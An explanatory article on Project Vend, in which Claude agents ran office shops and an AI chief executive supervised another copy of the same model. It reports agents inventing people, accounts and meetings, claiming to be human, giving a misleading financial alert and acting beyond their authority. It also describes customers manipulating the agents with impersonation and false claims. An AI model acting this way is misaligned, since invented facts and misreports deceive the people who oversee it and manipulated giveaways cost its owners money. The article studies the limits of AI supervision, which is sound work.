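# AI-run shops in which one copy of a model manages another: Project Vend and related experiments

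## What was Project Vend, and who reported to whom?

Project Vend is an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude run small shops in offices. In the spring of 2025, a single AI shopkeeper ran the first shop, a fridge in Anthropic's lunchroom. Later that year the companies gave the shopkeeper a chief executive, which was another copy of the same model, and a colleague that made T-shirts and hats.

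The shop handles very little money and is interesting mainly for its chain of command. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson and Backlund said they expect companies to drop human supervisors once AI systems work a thousand times faster than people, because waiting for a person would waste most of the gain. If they are right, other AI systems will do much of the supervising, and sometimes the supervisor will be the same model as the worker. The shop offers some early evidence on whether such a manager catches the worker's mistakes or makes the same ones.

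### Agents, copies and notes

A language model on its own replies to text with text and then stops. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a web search or a price change, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model runs again. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Vending-Bench, the simulation that preceded the shop, used about the most standard loop available, and that the software reminded the model to carry on whenever it took a turn without using a tool. The first version of the shop ran on almost the same code and took about three days to build, according to Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with both founders.

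A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The window has a fixed size, and a shop that trades for weeks generates far more text than fits. The shopkeeper therefore had tools for writing notes to itself on things like the current balance and projected cash flow, according to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's first post on the experiment, from June 2025. If an order dropped out of the window and the agent had never written it down, the model could no longer take it into account.

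The system prompt sits at the top of the context window and contains the standing instructions that give the agent its role, goal and limits. At the start, two copies of a model differ mostly in this prompt. They share the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that a model's skills and habits depend on, but they don't share messages or notes unless somebody connects them. So a copy told to be a chief executive and a copy told to be a shopkeeper will write quite different things, but both will have any weakness that comes from training.

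### Phase one: a shopkeeper with no boss

The shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its makers called it Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The system prompt told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit from products it could buy from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius reported to no one in the business. It could search the web, send email, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack to its customers, who were all Anthropic employees.

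The prompt described only part of Andon Labs' role. It introduced the staff as humans who would restock the machine for an hourly fee, but did not mention that Andon Labs was also playing the wholesaler or that the email tool could not reach the outside world. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, his New Yorker article on Anthropic, writes that routing wholesaler messages through Andon Labs was a precaution that proved justified. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' database and that a person checked any big purchase. The staff approved most of these but rejected some, such as a $6,000 titanium cube.

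Claudius did parts of the job competently. It quickly found two sellers of the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel when an employee asked for it, and it started a pre-order service after another employee suggested one. Anthropic's staff immediately began trying to make it misbehave, but it turned down requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

The shop still lost money. Anthropic charted its net value from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The value fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770 in that time, according to Inc.'s *That Time AI Ran a Passive Income Small Business*. The steepest drop came from metal cubes. An employee had asked, not very seriously, for a cube of tungsten, an extremely dense metal, and the cubes became popular. Claudius quoted prices without researching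 them, bought a large batch, and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus writes that one day of cube sales in April cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent. If the shop was still worth close to its opening $1,000, that day accounts for well over half of the month's loss.

Claudius also lost money, more slowly, through discounts. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, applying those codes to prices it had already quoted to other people, and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when staff made up about 99 percent of its customers. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This error matters most for what came later because Claudius had all the information it needed and had even stated the right policy.

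Claudius also made more obvious errors. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up on the payment service Venmo. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

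Anthropic blamed some of this on missing tools and some on training. Developers train Claude to be a helpful assistant, and such an assistant tends to grant requests. A habit of granting them at the expense of the assigned goal is eagerness to please, which researchers call sycophancy.

The oddest lapse began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. On the morning of 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius responded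 by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with the security team that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode, though it acknowledged that the set-up was a little deceptive, because Claudius's instructions referred to email while its messages actually went through Slack. In a fuller account to The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said the lapse lasted more than 36 hours. He said it started in an exchange with Backlund, whose curt replies Claudius had complained about, and that the claim to be human then spread to the conversations Claudius was having with customers at the same time. Petersson guessed, while saying he was no great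 expert, that the invented meeting notes happened to contain the right words to cancel out what came before. The episode shows that a false idea can spread from one of an agent's conversations to another, and that a note can influence the agent that reads it even if the note is false.

Anthropic's shop grew to three agents soon after June. That month, the company had written that odd behaviour of this kind could cascade once AI agents manage more of the economy, especially among agents that run on related models and share the same weaknesses.

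### Phase two: a chief executive and a merchandise maker

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (18 December 2025) reports that the project's two phases had no clear boundary, because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the system as it ran. It is also unclear when the chief executive agent was introduced, though early summer seems most likely. One of its published messages concerns third-quarter targets, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (28 August 2025) describes a chief executive agent that had by then worked beside two other agents for months.

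Claudius moved to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either one for shopkeeping and added no new defences against trickery. It did improve Claudius's tools, adding customer-management software, a proper web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. Claudius could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them.

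Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, because a single agent with ten Slack conversations open at once had to keep switching between unrelated orders. Each branch handled its own thread and shared some memory with the others. Backlund told Latent Space that customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper.

The companies put Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius did not put money first, so they wanted a second agent to watch over it, and they prompted that agent "super hard to be super capitalistic". Backlund recalled instructions to build a vending empire. Anthropic confirms that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so boss and employee differed in their prompts and in the messages and tools that went with each job.

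Typically, a customer asked for something in Slack, and Claudius looked up suppliers, cost and delivery time and worked out a price. Claudius was supposed to get Cash's approval for any concession the customer wanted and for other financial matters. Cash set goals through a tool for "objectives and key results", a common format for company targets, such as selling 100 items that week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic had created for the agents alone, where they also discussed strategy.

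In one published message, Cash, whose job was to watch the numbers, congratulates Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and restates the rules that the chief executive must approve every financial decision and that no price may leave a margin below 50 percent. Cash sets the quarter's revenue target at $15,000, with $2,649.20 earned so far, and gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25, though the target minus the earnings is $12,350.80. No one has reported any harm from the error.

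The third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise to customers' specifications. Most of it was clothing, though its best-selling custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Anthropic's diagram puts Cash at the top, with Slack channels connecting it to Claudius, Clothius and the human staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

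| Agent | Work in phase two | Main tools | Answered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Took requests, researched and priced goods, sold food and drink | Slack, browser, customer records, inventory with costs, payment links | Seymour Cash |
| Clothius | Designed and ordered custom merchandise | Design and ordering tools | Seymour Cash |
| Seymour Cash | Set targets, ruled on discounts and other money matters | Objectives tool, the agents' Slack channel | Staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs |

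People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, first in San Francisco and then in New York and London as well. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a person had to complete each purchase. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand and screened outgoing email. Through that screening, it stopped one agent from writing to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license language-processing algorithms for a customer. Staff also stepped in when customers had talked the agents into something foolish, and rewrote the prompts afterwards.

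By the time of the Latent Space interview, the agents were running on a later Sonnet model and had divided the work differently. Cash took on new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Backlund thought Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so the shop had less need for a manager to restrain it.

Cash's contribution as manager is hard to isolate because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the prompts and the chain of command over the same few months, and never ran the shop with only Cash removed. Anthropic judged that Cash hadn't been much help as chief executive, but without a controlled comparison.

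### What the public record contains

Anthropic's two posts are the main sources. They include an excerpt from the original system prompt (with the opening balance left as a placeholder), charts of the shop's value and profits, and a few messages. Anthropic published mostly percentages and ratios about the chief executive's decisions, not the decisions themselves.

Andon Labs' August report is much broader, covering seven machines in the offices of several AI and AI-adjacent companies, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Its eight examples are anonymised and cut for length, and it never names the office where the chief executive worked. The details fit Anthropic's shop very well, since both the chief executive and its subordinate ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The business name "Vendings and Stuff", which Claudius chose, doesn't confirm this, because an agent running on OpenAI's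 gpt-oss-20b uses the same name in another example.

According to the same report, staff could follow nearly every exchange with customers but could not keep up with the messages between agents, the models' reasoning and their use of tools. They handed that material to other language models, some of which saw only short overlapping stretches of it. Andon Labs also gave its agents a place for private notes and told them nobody else could see it, but monitored it. None of the eight examples comes from those notes. Backlund said in 2026 that the team skims the logs, has models read them occasionally, and is probably missing some things.

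*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) is Joanna Stern's account in The Wall Street Journal of three weeks with the system in the paper's newsroom, from mid-November. Claudius started on Sonnet 3.7 with $1,000 and no manager, and nearly 70 journalists eventually had access to it. After a week the newsroom received the newer version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, added Seymour Cash as manager, and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 on its own. Stern stocked the machine herself and could read the agents' private channel, so she is the only independent witness to what Claudius and Cash wrote to each other, though Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the whole system. The newsroom got the better model and the manager on the same day, so its test, like Anthropic's, can't separate their effects.

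In interviews, the founders explained the project's motives and mechanics from memory. Petersson, for example, told Latent Space that the first shop ran on Sonnet 3.5, while Anthropic's post gives the model as Sonnet 3.7. Andon Labs also makes its money by testing models for AI companies, and Anthropic was an early customer. When asked how they balance candour against those relationships, Petersson called the situation tricky and said the pressure would ease only once their tests became a standard that companies could not quietly skip.

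Neither company appears to have released fuller logs by October 2026. The published messages are good evidence that the agents did particular things, but only the two companies can check the counts of how often they did them.

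## Did the AI chief executive stop the shopkeeper from giving money away?

The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, only partly stopped the giveaways. Andon Labs and Anthropic brought in Cash because the shopkeeper, Claudius, kept granting discounts and handing out free items. Anthropic reports that after Cash took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. Cash also denied more than one hundred of Claudius's requests for financial leniency toward customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic counts all of both as lost revenue. It concluded that the shop may have started making money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

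The refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what Claudius asked for, since a manager with a careful employee would also approve most requests, and Anthropic has not published the requests. The best account of how Cash decided them comes from Backlund's interview with Latent Space. He said Cash was strict at first and kept track of the margins. Claudius would then reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, Cash would make an exception, and after more back and forth the two agents would agree. On this account, Cash learned about the customer's situation from an agent the customer had already persuaded.

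Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests Claude, gave a more favorable account in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. He presented the chief executive as the fix for scams, such as when a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount. He also said that Cash and Claudius negotiate and eventually settle on a price. If so, the rule that the chief executive must approve every financial decision was weaker than it sounds, because negotiations tend to end between the two opening positions, and Claudius often started from a price that a customer had talked it into.

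### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Whether the shop gave away less money overall depends on how many discounts and refunds there were to begin with, and Anthropic published only the changes. The starting numbers matter because the shop gives up the whole price of an item on a refund but only a fraction of it on a discount. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the 80 percent fall in discounts and the tripling of refunds. Every item costs the customer $10.

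| Invented example | Before the manager | After the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of 20% | 50 × $2 = $100 | 10 × $2 = $20 |
| Full refunds | 5 × $10 = $50 | 15 × $10 = $150 |
| Revenue forgone | $150 | $170 |

This shop makes 30 fewer concessions than before but forgoes $20 more in revenue. If it had started with one refund instead of five, the revenue forgone would have fallen from $110 to $50. With 20 percent discounts, the shop breaks even if it started with four refunds for every 50 discounts. If it started with more refunds than that, it gives away more with a manager than it did without one.

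The same sum can include free items and store credits. Suppose every item has the same price and a store credit is worth one item. Before it had a manager, the shop granted D discounts at an average rate d, R refunds, C store credits and F free items. Cutting discounts by 80 percent saves 0.8dD items' worth of revenue, and halving free items saves 0.5F. Tripling refunds costs an extra 2R, and doubling credits costs an extra C. The shop therefore forgoes more revenue than before whenever 2R + C exceeds 0.8dD + 0.5F. Anthropic's figures include the multipliers but not the values of D, d, R, C or F.

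Anthropic also doesn't report sales volume or say which periods it compared. During phase two, the business added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. If sales tripled between the periods compared, three times as many refunds would mean the refund rate hadn't changed, and discounts would have fallen even more per sale than in total.

Some refunds were probably owed. In phase two Claudius could collect payment before ordering, so customers whose orders fell through were due their money back, and the payment links alone could have increased the number of refunds. Those refunds cost the shop only the profit it would have made. When the customer keeps the goods, a refund also costs the shop what it paid for them. If a $10 item cost the shop $5, a 20 percent discount cuts the profit from $5 to $3, while a full refund turns it into a $5 loss. Anthropic describes the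 refunds and credits as replacing discounts, which suggests that it saw many of them as leniency, but it doesn't break them down by reason.

Cash denied more than one hundred requests and approved roughly eight times as many, so it probably approved more than 800. Assuming each approval cost the shop $5, the total would have been about $4,000. That is nearly ten days of revenue at $408.75 a day, a daily figure on which Cash once congratulated Claudius.

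In the same message, Cash understated the gap between earnings and target by $63.55. It gave the correct figure for progress, 17.7 percent of the target, so it had the right inputs but got the subtraction wrong.

Cash's goals may have mattered more than its arithmetic. A shop can reach a revenue target, or a goal of selling 100 items in a week, by selling cheaply. Cash's rule against margins below 50 percent should have discouraged that. Yet the shop lost 50 percent on its own branded hats, according to The Decoder's description of Anthropic's chart of the best-selling products, and Anthropic says it isn't entirely sure why they sold so cheaply. The top-selling stress ball made more than 40 percent, which may also have been under Cash's floor. Cash may have introduced or dropped the rule partway through, but it evidently didn't hold the shop to it throughout. The only priority in the message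 was to watch tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery", a phrase businesses use for making amends to an unhappy customer.

### What else changed before the shop made money

The order of events doesn't suggest that Cash made the shop profitable. The Decoder describes Anthropic's weekly chart as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent profits only from October. On 28 August, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular intervention by its staff and months of work by its chief executive agent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the shop must have moved to that model close to the start of the steady profits, or after it. This timing hints that the new model helped but doesn't show it, because the chart combines all the locations and a new shop could shift the total by itself. Anthropic was also more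 guarded about the profits than The Decoder. It said that loss-making weeks were largely gone, and joked that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

The new tools always showed Claudius the cost of each item, which made it less likely to repeat the below-cost cube sales of phase one, whether or not anyone was supervising. Claudius could also look up past orders in the customer records, and could in principle have used them to check customers' claims that it had promised them something.

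Anthropic rates the compulsory checks on prices and delivery times among the most effective changes. Prices and waiting times tended to increase, and Anthropic considered the results more realistic. Customers were not always pleased, and in one message that Graham showed CBS News, an employee asked why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

Two further changes could explain much of the drop in discounts, even if Cash had no effect. Anthropic says that better prompts made Claudius less prone to granting unwise discounts. It also says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals and had moved on to other tricks, which would have reduced discounts under any manager. Anthropic has not tried to estimate how much of the 80 percent drop was due to the manager, the prompts or the customers.

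In its first report on the shop, in June 2025, Anthropic suggested stronger prompts, structured reflection on how the business was doing, better search tools and software for keeping track of customers. Most of the changes it later said had worked were among these suggestions. Anthropic thought AI middle managers might plausibly be coming, but it did not propose one to fix Claudius's problems.

### Procedures, and a colleague with a separate job

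Anthropic explained the success of the checks by saying it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. A checklist is a kind of institutional memory, so an employee can avoid a common mistake without having to remember the last time someone made it. That suits an agent like Claudius, which did not reliably learn from its mistakes.

Still, an instruction in the prompt isn't enough by itself. Andon Labs lists two common mistakes by one of its agents: giving over-optimistic price estimates, and giving discounts despite explicit instructions not to. The compulsory price check probably did better than a plain ban because a ban leaves the agent to weigh the rule against a customer's pleading, and models trained to be helpful tend to give way. With the check, the agent has to look up the price on a supplier's website before it quotes the customer anything, and pleading can't change that price. Cash's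 approval came later, when the customer already had a quote and a reason why it should be lower, and Cash had to rely on Claudius for the facts.

Clothius, the merchandise agent, was the other addition that Anthropic thought worked. Anthropic attributed this partly to clearly separated roles, since Clothius took over a whole category of requests and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. It even made money on some types of tungsten cube, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought, which removed the need to pay someone else to put logos on them. Demand from Anthropic's employees for T-shirts and stress balls also contributed to Clothius's results.

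Cash's job overlapped with Claudius's far more than Clothius's did. Cash and Claudius both had a say in what customers paid, so using two agents for that decision helped only when they disagreed. According to Backlund, they did not disagree for long. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which it thinks makes sense because both ran on the same model.

### The case for the manager

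Anthropic's video on the project is more favourable to Cash than its written report. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their underlying architecture changed, and it went on to make a modest amount of money. But the video credits all of the changes together, and says that having Claude as both chief executive and store manager was perhaps "just too similar".

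A better argument for Cash starts from Claudius's failure in phase one to stick to its decision to end discount codes. Making an agent ask for approval is a reasonable remedy, and it can work even if the approver is lenient. Claudius may have turned some customers down itself because asking took an extra step or because it expected Cash to refuse. Cash's denials would not include these refusals, since Claudius never sent the requests, but discounts would fall, as Anthropic observed. The hundred or so denials also helped if Claudius would otherwise have said yes, and its record suggests that it usually would have.

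The large rise in refunds and credits counts against the argument that having to ask made Claudius stricter, unless higher sales and payment in advance explain it. It is at least as likely that customers who could no longer get a discount got their money back instead. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without knowing why the refunds were given.

Cash seems to have reduced one kind of giveaway, approved most of the others, and made little difference to whether the shop turned a profit. Anthropic suggested that Cash might have been a hindrance, but that would be true only if Claudius would have been stricter with refunds and credits when working alone, and nothing from phase one suggests that.

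Andon Labs kept the idea of a manager. According to Fortune (2026), each of its later stores and cafés runs on a lead agent that acts as an AI chief executive, with sub-agents handling procurement, customer communications and logistics. Like Clothius, these sub-agents have separate jobs.

### Reminders from people, and a shop run by formula

Andon Labs did find one kind of supervision that helped. When one of its employees or a well-meaning customer reminded an agent of its profit goal and asked it to consider whether its plan was feasible, the reminder helped offset the influence of the many customers trying to exploit it. One agent that had put its entire range on sale at $1 cancelled the orders after someone asked whether the sale was financially viable. A chief executive agent was supposed to provide such reminders all the time. The people who gave them, however, had not spent hours discussing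 the customers' troubles with Claudius, and they could see for themselves that the plan made no sense.

Andon Labs co-founder Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that a fixed algorithm could run a vending machine reasonably well by tracking what sold and sending automated orders, though he thought a great operator would need more, such as relationships with suppliers. His co-founder Petersson said that for the best performance he would have the agent lock in plans that worked and put most of the machine on autopilot, leaving a few slots for experiments.

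Researchers have since compared language models with a formula of this kind. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a single agent 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days, with one shared warehouse, 1,372 products to choose from and 40,000 yuan in cash. It based customer demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. New stock took three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. An agent's score was its cash at the end plus the cost price of its unexpired stock.

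The competitor was an ordinary program with no language model. It estimated demand from the previous 30 days of sales and decided how much to stock using a standard result from inventory theory, the newsvendor critical ratio. The ratio is the profit lost on a missed sale, divided by the sum of that profit and the cost of an unsold unit. If a missed sale loses 6 yuan and an unsold unit costs 2, the ratio is 0.75, and the program stocks enough to meet demand three times out of four. It restocked each site weekly, favoured products that had sold well, and tested whether small price changes earned more.

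The program finished with about 211,000 yuan and beat four of the five models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000 yuan and beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models all made money, but they averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, and none of their twelve runs reached the program's total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came fourth among the models with about 103,000 yuan. Its prices were the closest of any model's to the most profitable ones for the stock it had, so a manager whose main job was to approve prices would have had little to correct. It also wasted almost nothing, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days, sometimes while the right products were in the warehouse.

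AutoVend is evidence about stock-keeping but not generosity, because a formula simulates its customers' demand and they can't ask for a discount. Shi and colleagues ran each model only three times, in one simulated world, and none of the agents had a manager. One of their observations is relevant to Anthropic's point about checklists. On day 163, an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tried four times to put four units of a product into a machine when the warehouse had only three. It corrected the mistake, but on day 168 it made the same four impossible requests again.

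## Did the chief executive catch bad deals and forged orders?

The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, usually failed to catch bad deals and forged orders. Of the incidents that Anthropic, Andon Labs and reporters have described in detail, Cash stopped only one, a giveaway in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. A reporter with forged papers then got Cash to allow the giveaway again. People caught most of the other problems, and in one case Cash itself had written the bad deal.

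The incidents overrepresent Cash's mistakes, because people write up blunders that are funny or instructive and are less likely to report a bad request that Cash quietly turned down. Cash refused more than one hundred requests for leniency. The incidents are still the best evidence of how a bad deal could get past two agents and who eventually noticed it.

### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price set in advance. Anthropic reports that neither Claudius nor Cash saw a problem. Cash called the idea brilliant and found a wholesale supplier selling onions for $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. Cash then set the contract price at $0.65, the middle of that range, and wrote terms for 400 pounds, or $260 worth.

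Under these terms the engineer would buy the 400 pounds of onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the January price and $0.65 a pound. The shop would owe the engineer $4 for every cent the price was above $0.65, with no upper limit. At $0.80, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would owe $60. At $0.50 the engineer would owe the shop $60 instead.

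This would have been a poor deal even if it were legal. Cash had told Claudius never to price anything below a 50 percent margin, and the contract had no margin at all. If $0.65 was a fair guess at the January price, the shop could expect only to break even while taking on the risk that onions would become expensive. But $0.65 was just the midpoint of one supplier's current prices. The published terms also don't specify which January price counts. If it was the price the engineer paid, the engineer would end up paying $0.65 a pound whatever the seller charged, and would have no reason to look for a cheaper seller.

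The contract raised a legal problem because it worked like a future, an agreement that fixes a price now for goods at a later date. Traders can use futures to bet on a price without handling the goods, and Cash's contract was purely a bet, because the shop and the engineer would exchange no onions. According to Anthropic, the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts for onions. A lawyer would have to say whether the Act covers a private deal between an office shop and one employee, but the deal never got far enough for that to matter.

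Another employee told the agents about the Act. Cash cancelled the contract, apologised for "the initial overreach" and promised to stick to legal bulk sourcing. Nobody had pointed out the price risk, and Cash's published reply doesn't mention it. Cash had also suggested using the same kind of contract for other bulk goods, which the onion law doesn't cover.

Cash shares the blame with Claudius. It addressed the engineer directly and had researched suppliers itself, so it had the facts it needed to see the price risk. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the Act either, but most would probably have asked why a snack shop should bet on onion prices.

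### The security guard

A member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius that several people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of identifying them. It then asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour.

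Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed down and wrote that the job "would need CEO approval anyway". Anthropic adds that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

So Claudius knew that it needed Cash's approval for financial decisions, but it mentioned this only after somebody objected. Anthropic does not report that Claudius consulted Cash before making the offer. If the employee had accepted, Cash could have blocked the hire only if Claudius had then remembered to ask, so the approval rule depended on Claudius to follow it. Buying stock was different because Claudius could not pay suppliers, so it had to involve a person even if it forgot the rule.

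An agent may also invent a supervisor. Andon Labs describes an agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, that told Petersson a pricing and finance team set its prices and at least two members reviewed every change. When he asked for their names, the agent made up four people.

### The vote for a chief executive

Claudius had made a worse mistake about authority before Cash became chief executive. Anthropic and Andon Labs had prepared the new chief executive agent and let Claudius hold a staff vote on its name. According to Anthropic, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it without any evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had won the job, apparently because it had confused naming the chief executive with choosing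 one.

Petersson told Latent Space a somewhat different version of the story. He said an employee who wanted the name "Jimmy Apples" convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had told him every Apple employee supported it. The suggestion gained 164,000 votes, which Claudius called revolutionary for democracy. Petersson said another man argued that the vote was about who should be chief executive, got his friends to vote for him, and won.

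The two accounts also differ on how it ended. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back, while Petersson says the man resigned the next day. Both could be true if the overseers asked him to step down. Petersson was speaking from memory and could not recall how the name Seymour Cash came about, so Anthropic's written account is probably more reliable on the details.

No manager agent could have caught this mistake, since the vote was about the manager. The mistake also matters for Cash's later authority, because Claudius determined who was in charge partly from a chat thread where any customer could write. A persuasive enough customer could change Claudius's boss as well as its prices. Andon Labs also saw an agent set up its own board of directors and make a trusted customer the chairman.

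### The $1 Happy Hour

The most expensive deals on paper appear in the Andon Labs report of August 2025, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A customer had asked it to attach a trust score and a business score to every message, and Andon Labs thought it gave those scores far more weight than profit. To increase sales, it announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent added one to his order. His total, including a $10 bundle of other goods and three tungsten cubes, was $14.

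Another customer saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A third customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, then asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, an ordinary prepayment, but Ben told it to recalculate. It then agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

It also let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After subtracting that and $13 for his other orders, the agent told him he had $48,987 left. Andon Labs puts the loss on the deal at $49,000, the $50,000 of credit minus the $1,000 Ben handed back.

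Someone then asked the agent whether the sale was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert, estimating that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It said a "trusted advisor" called Craig had warned it about the finances, and asked whether it should revise the orders. In the end it cancelled them.

The shop was never likely to lose that much money, because the agents in Andon Labs' shops could not complete a purchase without a person, and no one was going to buy a truck. But the alert was misleading. The agent described Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection and wrote that the shop risked bankruptcy without it, even though by the agent's own earlier calculation, Ben had paid with credit the agent had just given him. A manager who saw only the alert would have thought that Ben's money was keeping the shop in business.

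Andon Labs doesn't say whether this agent had a manager. It labels the speaker "Agent", while in examples from its shop with a chief executive it uses "CEO Agent" and "Operations Agent". The agent also asked Andon Labs for help, not a superior. Both details suggest that it worked alone, but neither proves it. Another example in the report also uses the label "Agent", for an agent that signs its email "Operations Agent".

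### False names and false budgets

That email, which a human reviewer stopped, was the request to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Andon Labs says the customer behind it had pretended to have a $1 million budget, which the agent apparently believed.

Customers also exploited the way Andon Labs had connected its agents to Slack. The agents saw only users' names, so they could barely distinguish two people with the same name. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and used the copy to persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, again because a person had to complete the purchase. Andon Labs doesn't say whether a manager agent reviewed either request.

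The people who stopped the email and the laptops could spot the problems without following the conversations, because a vending machine business had no use for an algorithm from MIT and $5 was the wrong price for a laptop. They also controlled the email and the payment, so the agent could not go ahead without them. Cash had no such control over many of Claudius's decisions. Claudius could promise a customer something in Slack at any time, and Cash would learn about it only if Claudius or somebody else brought it up.

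Anthropic also mentions that employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price to profit from the difference. It does not say what Claudius or Cash decided.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), which introduces a radio interview with Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic lent a machine to Stern and her colleagues as its own staff lost interest in tricking the shop. Anthropic wanted the reporters to try the set-ups from both phases of its experiment in a hostile environment it did not control.

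For about the first week of the three-week test, Claudius had no chief executive and needed a person's approval for its purchases. The newer version, which reported to Cash, could place orders of up to $80 on its own.

At first Claudius refused unreasonable requests. *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, a Futurism article by Wilkins, quotes Claudius telling a journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It became easier to persuade as more journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged 140 messages with it and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", with everything free from noon to 2 p.m. on a Monday. The argument that worked was an appeal to its "communist roots", according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

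The sale was supposed to last two hours. Another staff member then convinced Claudius that charging for goods at any time was against the newspaper's policy, and it cut its prices to zero again. Claudius also bought the PlayStation after all, along with bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and gave them away. A passage from Stern's article, quoted in the newsletter NextDraft, says Claudius had been talked into buying the console for "marketing purposes". Claudius also offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray. Lewis-Kraus reports that Claudius had refused an Anthropic employee's request for broadswords that spring because medieval weapons were not suitable for a vending machine.

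A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so a person must have agreed to that purchase under either version's rules. Whoever approved it had a reason to, because the newspaper wanted to see what the agent would do and would have learned less by blocking every foolish order. The approval therefore doesn't mean that the human check failed in the way Cash's did. In Anthropic's offices, by contrast, staff stepped in when a deal went too far.

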